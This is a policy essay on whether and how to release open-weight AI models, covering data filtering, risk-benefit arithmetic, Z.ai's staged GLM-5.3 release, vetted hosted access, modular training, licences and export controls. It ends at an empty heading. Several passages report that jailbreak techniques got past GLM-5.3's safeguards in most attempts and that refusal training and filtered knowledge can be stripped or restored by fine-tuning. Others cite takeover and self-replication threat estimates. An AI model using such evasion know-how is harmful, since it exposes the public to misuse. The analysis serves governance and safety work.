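*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An automatic filter flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of biological vocabulary that might signal dangerous content. In one version, it removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. In another, a second program read the flagged documents from the final stage and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1%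 of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then gave the models a public test of weapons-related biology, designed to be harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they performed as well as the unfiltered model. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

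An attacker with the right equipment could continue past 10,000 steps at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get, since the test and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks. The models were small by today's standards, so the results may not apply to frontier models. OpenAI had roughly halved its use of some biological datasets in gpt-oss, a much weaker step than removing the subject, and saw no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

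Filtering training data withholds the same knowledge from researchers as from malicious actors. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tasks unrelated to the removed material, but a virologist's work is related to it. In the final stage of training, the simpler filter removed 9.4% of documents, nearly half of which the second program classified as acceptable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* mentions critics' similar complaint that methods for erasing knowledge from a finished model can weaken useful abilities.

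A developer that hosts a filtered model can reduce this loss for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could connect the model to a restricted database that only those users can access. If the weights are open, a virologist can give the model the missing papers, but so can anyone else who has them. Restoring the knowledge more fully takes money and expert data, which favours well-funded users whatever their intentions.

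### Weighing research against catastrophe

Some risk usually remains after filtering, so the developer has to compare it with what release would achieve. In the simplest version, release is worthwhile if

B > p × H

where B is the value of the research and defence that needs the weights, p is the probability of catastrophe that release adds, and H is the harm a catastrophe would do, in the same units as B. The break-even probability is B ÷ H. If B is 2 and H is 100, it is 2%, and the developer should release the model only if it thinks the added probability is lower.

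B counts only the benefits that hosted access could not provide. If three-quarters of the research could be done equally well through hosted access, B falls from 2 to 0.5 and the break-even probability falls to 0.5%. The harm from ordinary misuse, such as scams, should also be subtracted from B. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the original break-even probability of 2% would fall to 0.2%. Estimating p from worst-case test scores takes a lot of guesswork. With a break-even probability of 2%, two experts who put p at 1% and 3% would disagree about release, even though both would call a catastrophe unlikely.

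Researchers vastly outnumber malicious actors, but that alone does not settle whether to release a model. Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 users in the earlier example are malicious, and that the model gives each of the 20 the same small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Chance added for each malicious user | Probability of at least one catastrophe (p) | Expected harm (p × 100) | Decision if B is 2 |
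|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2 | Release |
| 0.1% | 1.98% | 1.98 | Almost exactly break-even |
| 1% | 18.2% | 18.2 | Withhold |

Legitimate users outnumber malicious ones by 4,999 to 1 in every row, but the decision differs between rows. B doesn't depend only on the number of researchers. A hundred thousand people who use a model to sort survey answers might add nothing to B if a hosted model would be enough, while ten people who discover how to make safeguards last could add a great deal. Once some researchers have found a flaw, others who find it again add much less.

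In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) guesses that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt calls this estimate quite uncertain. The post puts deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and the added yearly chance of a comparable pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1%. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate must assume a higher chance or include the possibility of much deadlier outbreaks.

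At $1 million to $10 million per life, the loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large, but still thinks release at this level would probably do more good than harm because of its benefits to safety research. He puts the chance of AI systems taking control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from that and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, a year of open access would break even if it reduced expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

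The answer depends heavily on how large one believes the expected toll to be. Someone who thinks it is a thousand times smaller would need open research to cut it by about 6% to justify release, which is far harder to believe. Greenblatt is cautious about the conclusion, declines to campaign for such releases, and says the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Greenblatt also thinks release would probably become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. The balance therefore has to be worked out again for each more capable generation.

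### When small risks accumulate

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues used that approach but warned that small increases in risk can build up to a High or Critical level over a series of releases. Tse and colleagues also warned that small increases can accumulate.

Suppose that each of ten releases adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Each is below the break-even probability of 2%, but together they add about 4.9%. Approving all ten can still be right if each brings the full benefit of 2. But the tenth probably doesn't, because researchers already have the ninth. If the tenth adds a benefit of only 0.3, its break-even probability is 0.3%, and it should not be released if it adds a 0.5% risk. Developers make a mistake when they compare a model's added risk with the total value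 of open models instead of the value that model adds.

The baseline can also drift. One developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than those before it, and a second then releases an equally dangerous one and correctly reports no added risk. A third can then release a model slightly more dangerous than those. A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI's definition of High, for example, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline can also lead a developer to withhold a model when equally dangerous ones are already widely available, which would deprive researchers of it and protect hardly anyone. A developer therefore needs to compare its model with both a fixed baseline and the models currently available. When the two comparisons conflict, it should ask whether its model would be easier to obtain, run or adapt than those already available.

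### The dispute of July 2026

This trade-off became a public argument when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning US policymakers about powerful open weights. Two days later, Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued against restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter's signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign.

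In its letter, Nvidia disputes that keeping weights secret is safe. Intruders can breach a closed model, and it can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If most of society depends on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. When the weights are public, many researchers can look for flaws and build safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software.

Thinking Machines offers more specific evidence. Researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by studying open weights, and that knowledge also helps companies with closed models. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI turned gpt-oss into tools that classify content according to a safety policy. When Hugging Face was broken into, closed models refused to help its staff, but an open one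 helped. These examples show that B is real, although a monitored fine-tuning service might have been enough for some of them. Thinking Machines sells such a service and says it captures most of the benefits of openness. The company also opposes releasing weights indiscriminately and proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied for the company in a statement on 27 July. He denied ever calling for a ban on open weights and asked instead for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the assumption that wide access would favour defenders, and gave biology as his main worry. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did for COVID-19, even with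 a US programme to speed up vaccines. If that is right, giving the same model to every virologist would not restore the balance, because the delay comes from trials, manufacturing and distribution. Amodei presents this as a concern to be tested before release, not as an established fact.

Both sides of the argument have commercial interests. Axios notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from more scrutiny of open ones, and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models. OpenAI appears on both sides. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer published tests to either side's assurances.

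Both sides, including Thinking Machines, treat testing as a necessary part of release. They differ more on what happens when attackers and defenders get the same model, and the answer varies by field. In cybersecurity, wide access helps defenders because they can use the model to find a flaw and fix it within days. Epoch AI's Firefox result shows the limit of that argument, because attackers can exploit a flaw after the fix becomes public but before users install it. In biology, defence could lag behind attack by years, and H is larger.

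A downloadable model is released with all its abilities together, so danger in biology can rule out a release that would have helped defenders in cybersecurity. Filtering the training data might avoid this, because it can remove dangerous knowledge of one subject without requiring the developer to tell users apart. Thinking Machines suspects that biology suits this approach because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings from particular documents, but warns that a capable model might work out the missing facts. Hacking ability is probably harder to remove, since it draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

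## Does giving vetted users earlier or fuller access separate the two groups?

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can let a small group use the model first, and can also give that group abilities it never publishes. Early access ends on release day, when everyone gets the same file. Fuller access can last as long as the developer keeps part of the system on its own servers.

OpenAI tried early access in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. In February it published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Before the November release, four outside research groups studied the full model. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated its text as only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version (6.91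 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI said this finding made it more inclined to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune the model to write extremist propaganda. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The partners helped OpenAI learn what the model could do, but in November 2019 OpenAI released it to everyone else too. OpenAI also did not fully control the timing, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model that August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

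### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model and held back the weights for about two weeks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that as the company expanded the last stage of training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the surprise was how much the model also improved at turning a flaw into a working attack (an exploit).

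During the delay, paying customers could use the hosted model through subscriptions that started at $18 a month. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for users it had verified under a "trusted access" programme, and a few security partners tested the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying a model's weights. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner has a connection to the company.

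Reports of the launch name some of the testers but don't explain how they were chosen. Z.ai said only that it would admit more partners "through a consistent and responsible process". *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech. All the testers it names are Chinese, although the software they examined included Android, Windows and macOS. Together they confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Axios attributes a similar total to Z.ai's GLM models as a whole, so earlier versions may have found some of the flaws. Z.ai announced the total on launch day, so at least some of this work came before the two-week delay.

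Sources disagree about when the delay ended. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology company, says Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, while KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a German AI news site, gives 28 August. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* shows Z.ai created the page on 25 August, but a developer can create a page before opening it to the public. The delay therefore lasted between 11 and 14 days. It may have been shorter for GLM-5.3-Flash, a version less than half the size, because *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Flash's weights as already public and the full model's as still to come.

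Z.ai had said it would use the delay to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and people who download them can remove it. Reports of the release do not include refusal rates for harmful requests before and after the delay, so it is hard to tell how much the extra work achieved.

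Publishing the model also undid most of the trusted access programme. An unverified user who could not reach the sensitive functions on Z.ai's servers in mid-August could run the model privately by the end of the month, because downloading it requires no verification. By 2 September, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model, and Hugging Face's later record shows 442,064. One person can download a model many times, so the number of users is probably smaller, but it is still far more than any individual vetting programme has handled.

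### A security review for very large hosts

The licence for the full model also requires vetting, but of companies that host the model rather than people who use it. It closely follows the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software almost without limit, but adds a clause about companies that sell access to the model or to fine-tuning. According to noze, such a company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have earned more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

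The clause excludes companies that build the model into a particular feature of their own product and companies that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere. Flash has the plain MIT licence, which contains no such condition.

A review of this kind could do some good, because a large host sees its customers' requests and could filter them. It could also serve a commercial purpose, since it affects the companies most able to take hosting business from Z.ai. But it does not cover a small host that promises its customers privacy, or an attacker who rents a few machines.

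### What outside testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. On 29 September Anthropic, which sells competing models and does not publish their weights, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

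The next table compares their results with the scores Z.ai published at launch. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can build exploits.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | ExploitGym, six-hour budget | 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks |
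| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |

GLM-5.3 looks well behind in CAISI's figures but almost level in Anthropic's. Vonk attributes part of the difference to scoring, because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models available, while Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which was by then more than five months old. A model about four months behind the leaders should do roughly as well as a leading model of that age, so the two assessments are largely consistent. Both organisations tested the American models with their safeguards switched off.

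Z.ai's own comparisons need some care. The company adjusted its "six-hour" budget for how fast each model produces text, so it is not six hours of clock time. noze adds that the model card does not list Anthropic's and OpenAI's models among those that Z.ai itself ran on ExploitGym.

When the security company Irregular simulated longer attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Kimi K3, another leading open model, had looked much less dangerous in July. In tests by American and British government institutes that month, it did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

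Anthropic's most critical finding is that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 was released "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Even the 64% rate leaves little protection against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 95% of the time.

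Several testers with different interests provided the evidence on capability, but this finding about safeguards comes only from a competitor. It is still plausible, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had described the previous model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed" in July. A comparison with Claude also partly compares two ways of releasing a model, because a company that hosts its model can block techniques that it cannot block on someone else's machine.

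### Z.ai's case for small defenders

At the launch, before either assessment, Z.ai had argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than controlled by a few companies with closed models. It wrote on X, "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." It also started a programme, Open Source Shield, which offers to audit selected projects and give defenders access to the model.

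Small teams have trouble getting vetted access. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for them and no time to apply. Even a well-known company can lack access when it needs it, as Hugging Face did when it met refusals during its July break-in.

But the programme also weakens the case for publishing the weights immediately. If Z.ai scans a volunteer's public code on its own servers, the volunteer learns about the flaws without downloading anything. Scanning is a poor substitute for the weights when a team's code or logs are confidential, or when the team does not want to depend on a Chinese company's servers.

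### What a head start can buy

While only defenders have a model, they can use it to find flaws and write fixes, then persuade people to install them. The developer can also learn where its safeguards fail, and outsiders can check the developer's tests.

Two weeks is a short time even for checking tests. Counting from 28 August, CAISI took 20 days to publish its assessment and Anthropic took 32 days to publish. They may have started late or spent time on other work, but at that pace neither would have finished before the release, even with full access from launch day.

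Finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. An earlier post by noze (2026), also titled *GLM-5.3*, cites the CyberGym paper, in which 759 crashes that AI had produced in real software led to just 9 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. Someone had to sort through about 84 crashes for each flaw. Z.ai's partners had done this sorting for their 2,436 flaws, an average of nine per project, but the projects' maintainers still had to write and test the fixes.

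Users then have to install them. For any one flaw, the head start is long enough if

d + f + u ≤ h + a

where d is the number of days defenders take to find and confirm the flaw, f is the time the maintainer takes to write a fix, u is the time users take to install it, h is the length of the head start, and a is the time attackers need after the release to find the same flaw and exploit it.

Some evidence for f and u dates from before AI found flaws in bulk. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, after a fix became available, organisations took about 55 days to deal with half of the critical flaws on a US government list of those under attack. The last row of the table uses these two figures. The other numbers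 are invented, including the three days for finding a flaw.

| Software | Find (d) | Fix (f) | Install (u) | Total | Against a 14-day head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website that its owner can update directly | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 days | 6 days to spare |
| Browser that updates itself | 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 days | 3 days short |
| Typical business software | 3 | 52 | 55 | 110 days | 96 days short |

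Two weeks can therefore be enough for software that one company controls and can update quickly. For typical business software, it is enough only if attackers need another 96 days after the release. That seems unlikely for a flaw whose fix is already public, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. Even after 110 days, about half of the organisations in Verizon's data would not have installed the fix.

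The sum is rough because it adds an average to a median. AI may also now help maintainers write fixes faster, or it may bring them more reports than they can handle, as nine confirmed flaws at once would for a project with one volunteer. The head start was longer than two weeks for flaws that Z.ai's partners reported before 14 August, and there was none for flaws that other defenders found after the weights came out.

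Some weaknesses will outlast any realistic head start, because people run old devices that no longer receive updates and programmers add new flaws with new code. The calculation also applies only to harms that defenders can fix quickly; two weeks of early access would help very little against a new pathogen.

### Dates and conditions

Z.ai had not finished its assessments when it announced how long the delay would last. It kept to that schedule after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

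Thinking Machines proposes widening access to a model in stages, using evidence to decide each step. Defenders would first get early access to the hosted model to find weaknesses and repair their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The company would give the public monitored access before it considered opening the weights, so that it could see how people misused the model while it could still respond. A model could remain at any stage until the evidence changed, so its weights might never be opened.

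This plan offers researchers more than most outsiders got from GPT-2's partners or Z.ai's. People who study how safeguards fail could examine a model's internals without the model becoming public. If they worked on the developer's servers, they would also have no file to leak.

The hardest decision in the plan is when to move to the next stage. Thinking Machines says it has yet to settle what evidence should justify the move, or how to measure whether society is ready. For cybersecurity, a company could use the sum above as one such measure and wait until users had installed fixes for most of the serious flaws its partners had found. But Thinking Machines notes that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant, and a rival may publish a similar model during the wait, as the Brown researchers did with GPT-2.

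### Lasting separation on hosted models

Anthropic and OpenAI separate users for longer by never publishing the weights. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

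Anthropic has since offered the public Claude Fable 5, which has cybersecurity safeguards, and vetted organisations Mythos 5, which Baptista and Chen describe as the same model without those safeguards. OpenAI has a separate cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made "more permissive and capable" in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Both companies require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits.

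Under these programmes, a company can answer the same question differently depending on who asks, which is impossible with a downloadable model. It can give a registered hospital security team a working exploit to test the hospital's own network, and refuse the same request from a stranger. If someone later uses the team's account as an attacker would, the company can close it. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also screens requests automatically for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons.

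The programmes leave out some legitimate users. Registration by organisation favours large companies over independent researchers. Vetted users also cannot inspect or keep the model, so they must rely on the company to continue offering it.

For any particular ability, the separation lasts only until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. Estimates of that interval in cybersecurity differ, but all are in months:

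- CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for the previous generation, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, used a combined index of cyber tests to place GLM-5.3.

Project Glasswing began 143 days before 28 August, when a model that Anthropic considers similarly capable was available to everyone. Its members therefore had about ten times as long as Z.ai's partners had between launch and release. Based on figures from Project Zero and Verizon, it takes about 107 days to write a fix and get half of the affected organisations to install it. Members who found a flaw in the first 36 days could expect half of those organisations to have installed the fix by 28 August,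 but members who found one in July probably could not.

An opinion piece published by Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on securing their own systems and those of companies. If the lag stays at a few months, the piece is right about any single model. It is less persuasive against restricting access at all, because improving security takes time, and restrictions are one way to gain that time. Vetted defenders can also move to a newer hosted model when an older one's abilities become public. They would then keep a lead of several months, even though attackers would eventually get each ability.

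### Building the separation into the model

A developer could also publish most of a model and withhold one dangerous ability. This relies on modular training, in which the developer teaches the model a chosen subject in a part of its weights that can later be removed.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small share of the weights in each layer of a model for one subject. Training on text labelled as belonging to that subject changed only the reserved weights. After training, they set those weights to zero, which removed most of what the model knew about the subject. A developer could publish this reduced model and give vetted users the full one, with both coming from a single training run.

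When some labels were wrong, modular training also gave a better balance than filtering between removing the chosen subject and keeping the rest. Any dangerous document that a filter misses trains the whole model. With reserved weights, the model tends to store what it learns from a missed document with the rest of what it has learned about the subject, so removing those weights removes much of it too.

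The researchers trained their model on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the knowledge to remove. Restoring that knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did with an earlier method that erased knowledge from a finished model. But their model had only 254 million parameters, about one three-thousandth as many as GLM-5.3, and ordinary biology articles are a mild substitute for knowledge of weapons, so the result may not hold for a frontier model.

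This would serve a virologist better than filtering, which removes the knowledge for everyone. The developer could vet the virologist and provide the complete model on its own servers. Sending out the missing part as a file would be riskier, because a single leak would let anyone restore the ability. Deciding who is a genuine researcher would be just as hard, but the developer would only have to do it for the few people who need that subject. The tens of thousands who use open-weight models for other work could download the rest without applying.

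Hacking ability would probably be harder to separate than biology, just as it is harder to filter out. A developer also has to choose the subject before training, which is difficult when an ability develops faster than expected. Separation could be tried in the last stage of training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from that stage, which included exercises in finding software flaws. Z.ai could have trained one version without those exercises for publication and another with them for verified users. The published version might still have become better at hacking as its programming improved, but comparing the two would have shown how much of the danger came from the exercises.

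## What can licences, laws and hosting sites do once the weights are out?

Most developers publish the whole model without reserving any part for vetted users. Anyone who wants to limit its use afterwards has to rely on the licence, the websites that distribute the file, or the law, each of which distinguishes between users differently.

| Tool | How it sorts people | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
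| Licence | By what they do with the model | After a breach, if the developer finds out |
| Hosting site's rules | By account, or by what someone uploads | At upload, at download or after a complaint |
| Export control | By nationality, location and end use | Before a transfer |
| Criminal law | By what they did and what they intended | After an offence, which can be an attempt |

### What a licence forbids

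Some licences include a use-restriction clause, which lists prohibited uses of the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) quotes one from Google's terms for Gemma, a family of open-weight models. The terms forbid certain uses, such as making pornography, and anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include a copy of the agreement. The permissions and prohibitions are the same for professors and fraudsters.

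About a fifth of models come with rules on how they may be used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of the models it covered used a custom licence with a use policy, and another 3.4% were Gemma models with a separate policy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with such rules have been taking a growing share of downloads, while the share for models whose licences allow any use has been shrinking.

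A developer can't simply add a list of forbidden uses to a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, grants broad rights to use the work and sets all the conditions for passing it on. *Current Model Cards* argues that these terms leave no legal room for a separate use policy, and that the licence often overrides such a policy.

Some developers have changed their minds about licence restrictions. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, started with a restrictive licence, switched to an open-source one and then switched back. DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) links these changes to uncertainty about clauses that nobody had standardised or tested in court.

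Normally only the developer can enforce the clause, because the licence is a permission from a copyright owner. Someone who loses money to a scam run with the model is not a party to the licence. Even the developer may have a weak case, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out. If it does not, ignoring the clause may not infringe copyright. The developer might instead sue for breach of contract, but that is harder against someone who got a derivative model from a stranger and never agreed to the original terms.

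*Acceptable Use Policies* still expects companies to comply, because they want to avoid the risk of a legal dispute. Such policies therefore restrain identifiable users with legal departments and something to lose. They do little to stop anonymous criminals, and Meta's ban on military uses did not stop the makers of ChatBIT.

### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

Gemma's rule about passing on the agreement works only if people follow it at every step. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often restrictions stay visible. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it. Of the original models, 1,916 had licences that restricted harmful uses. The team traced the 133,812 descendants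 of these models for up to ten steps, where a step might be fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another.

An automatic classifier searched the licence texts for restrictions. In a test on 200 licences, 96% of those it flagged contained restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that had them.

Public evidence of the restrictions fell by half about every 1.31 steps away from the original model, often because the next developer had left out the licence. At the first step, the public record was complete enough to judge the status of only 38% of models. The figure rose above 50% at some points between the second and fourth steps, then dropped to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon", because from there on at least 80% of models lack enough public evidence to show which restrictions apply.

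The loss at the first step probably matters more than the horizon, because most derivatives are only a few steps from an original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with two or more rounds of changes accounted for 7% of downloads.

Other studies found similar problems. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports that 55% of the models it analysed had at least one licensing risk or conflicting label, mostly because of poor record-keeping. Some derivatives of Llama 3 were labelled Apache 2.0, and about half of the models made directly from Gemma had lost their licence information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that some developers had released derivatives of non-commercial models under the MIT licence. People who download a mislabelled derivative can break a restriction without knowing it exists, or use the label as an excuse if they do know.

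Xu and colleagues measured only which restrictions the public can see. A restriction may still be legally binding even if its label is gone, and a visible one may be unenforceable. The study also covers one site at one point in time, leaves out repositories with restricted access, and does not show how often people break the rules.

A comparison with ordinary software suggests that the loss is not inevitable. Xu and colleagues scored the licences of Python packages from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strict). Among packages that depended on strictly licensed ones, the average fell to 0.42 after two steps and then roughly levelled off. They attribute the difference to software packages listing their dependencies in machine-readable form. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities through the weights, but its origin goes unrecorded unless its maker writes it down.

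### What hosting sites can enforce

A site that distributes models could make uploaders supply the missing information. Xu and colleagues simulated three such policies. In two, the site filled in a missing licence from the model's ancestors. Neither moved the horizon at less than 50% enforcement, partly because many models had no ancestor with a clear licence. The third required a licence declaration for every model, with "restricted" as the default when no ancestor had one. It moved the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 steps at 75%, although the results at 75% ranged from 8 to more than 30 steps.

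Xu and colleagues also propose that hosting sites keep a register of which models were derived from which, and that developers embed licence information in the weights themselves. Honest users would then know which rules applied to them. A malicious uploader could still lie about a model's origin or post the model elsewhere.

Sites can also take models down. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models connected with China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. One was a fine-tuned singing model. Staff said it clearly served political purposes, which the custom licence of an underlying project forbade. Because Hugging Face controls its own pages, it could remove the model without a court deciding whether copyright covers weights. A licence that is hard to enforce in court can therefore still give a site grounds for removing a derivative.

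The case also shows how poorly such removals target malicious use. It involved a singing politician, which is far less serious than a biological weapon, and the site acted because of a term that one developer happened to have written. A site that removed every model without safeguards would take down copies that evaluators had posted for each other as well as those meant for criminals.

If Hugging Face checked every downloader's identity, instead of letting each developer decide whether to gate a model, the false refusals and delays that gates cause would affect its whole catalogue. Checking uploaders looks more practical, because there are fewer of them and one derivative can reach thousands of people. Uploaders who had to give their real names might also think harder about what they posted. But the check would burden people with honest reasons for anonymity, and anyone determined to avoid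 it could use a torrent, as LLaMA's leaker did.

Lawfare described talk in Washington in September 2026 of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table". Because such measures would target models by country of origin, American safety researchers and American criminals would both lose a convenient source of Chinese models.

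### Export controls and published weights

Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. They distinguish between users, and a government can refuse permission before a transfer happens. US controls also apply within the country, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

US export controls largely stop applying once weights are public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the main US regulations exempt software that is already widely available. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of the weights of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule exempted open-weight models. A developer might therefore have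 needed a licence to email its secret weights to one foreign laboratory, but not to post them publicly. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

Export controls without this exemption would be hard to administer, even though the exemption looks odd. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to verify their users, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse inside the country. A nationality check would not stop an American who wants to attack an American hospital. Another Just Security article observes that lawmakers designed the rules for transfers between known parties, whereas anonymous users around the world can download open models.

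Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Computing hardware is one candidate, since the largest models need expensive chips and the Diffusion Rule also banned exports of advanced chips to China and Russia. The moment before publication is another, because the exemption does not yet cover weights that are still private. Chip controls affect states and large organisations most, since a small group can rent machines or use a smaller model.

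### The order of 12 June 2026

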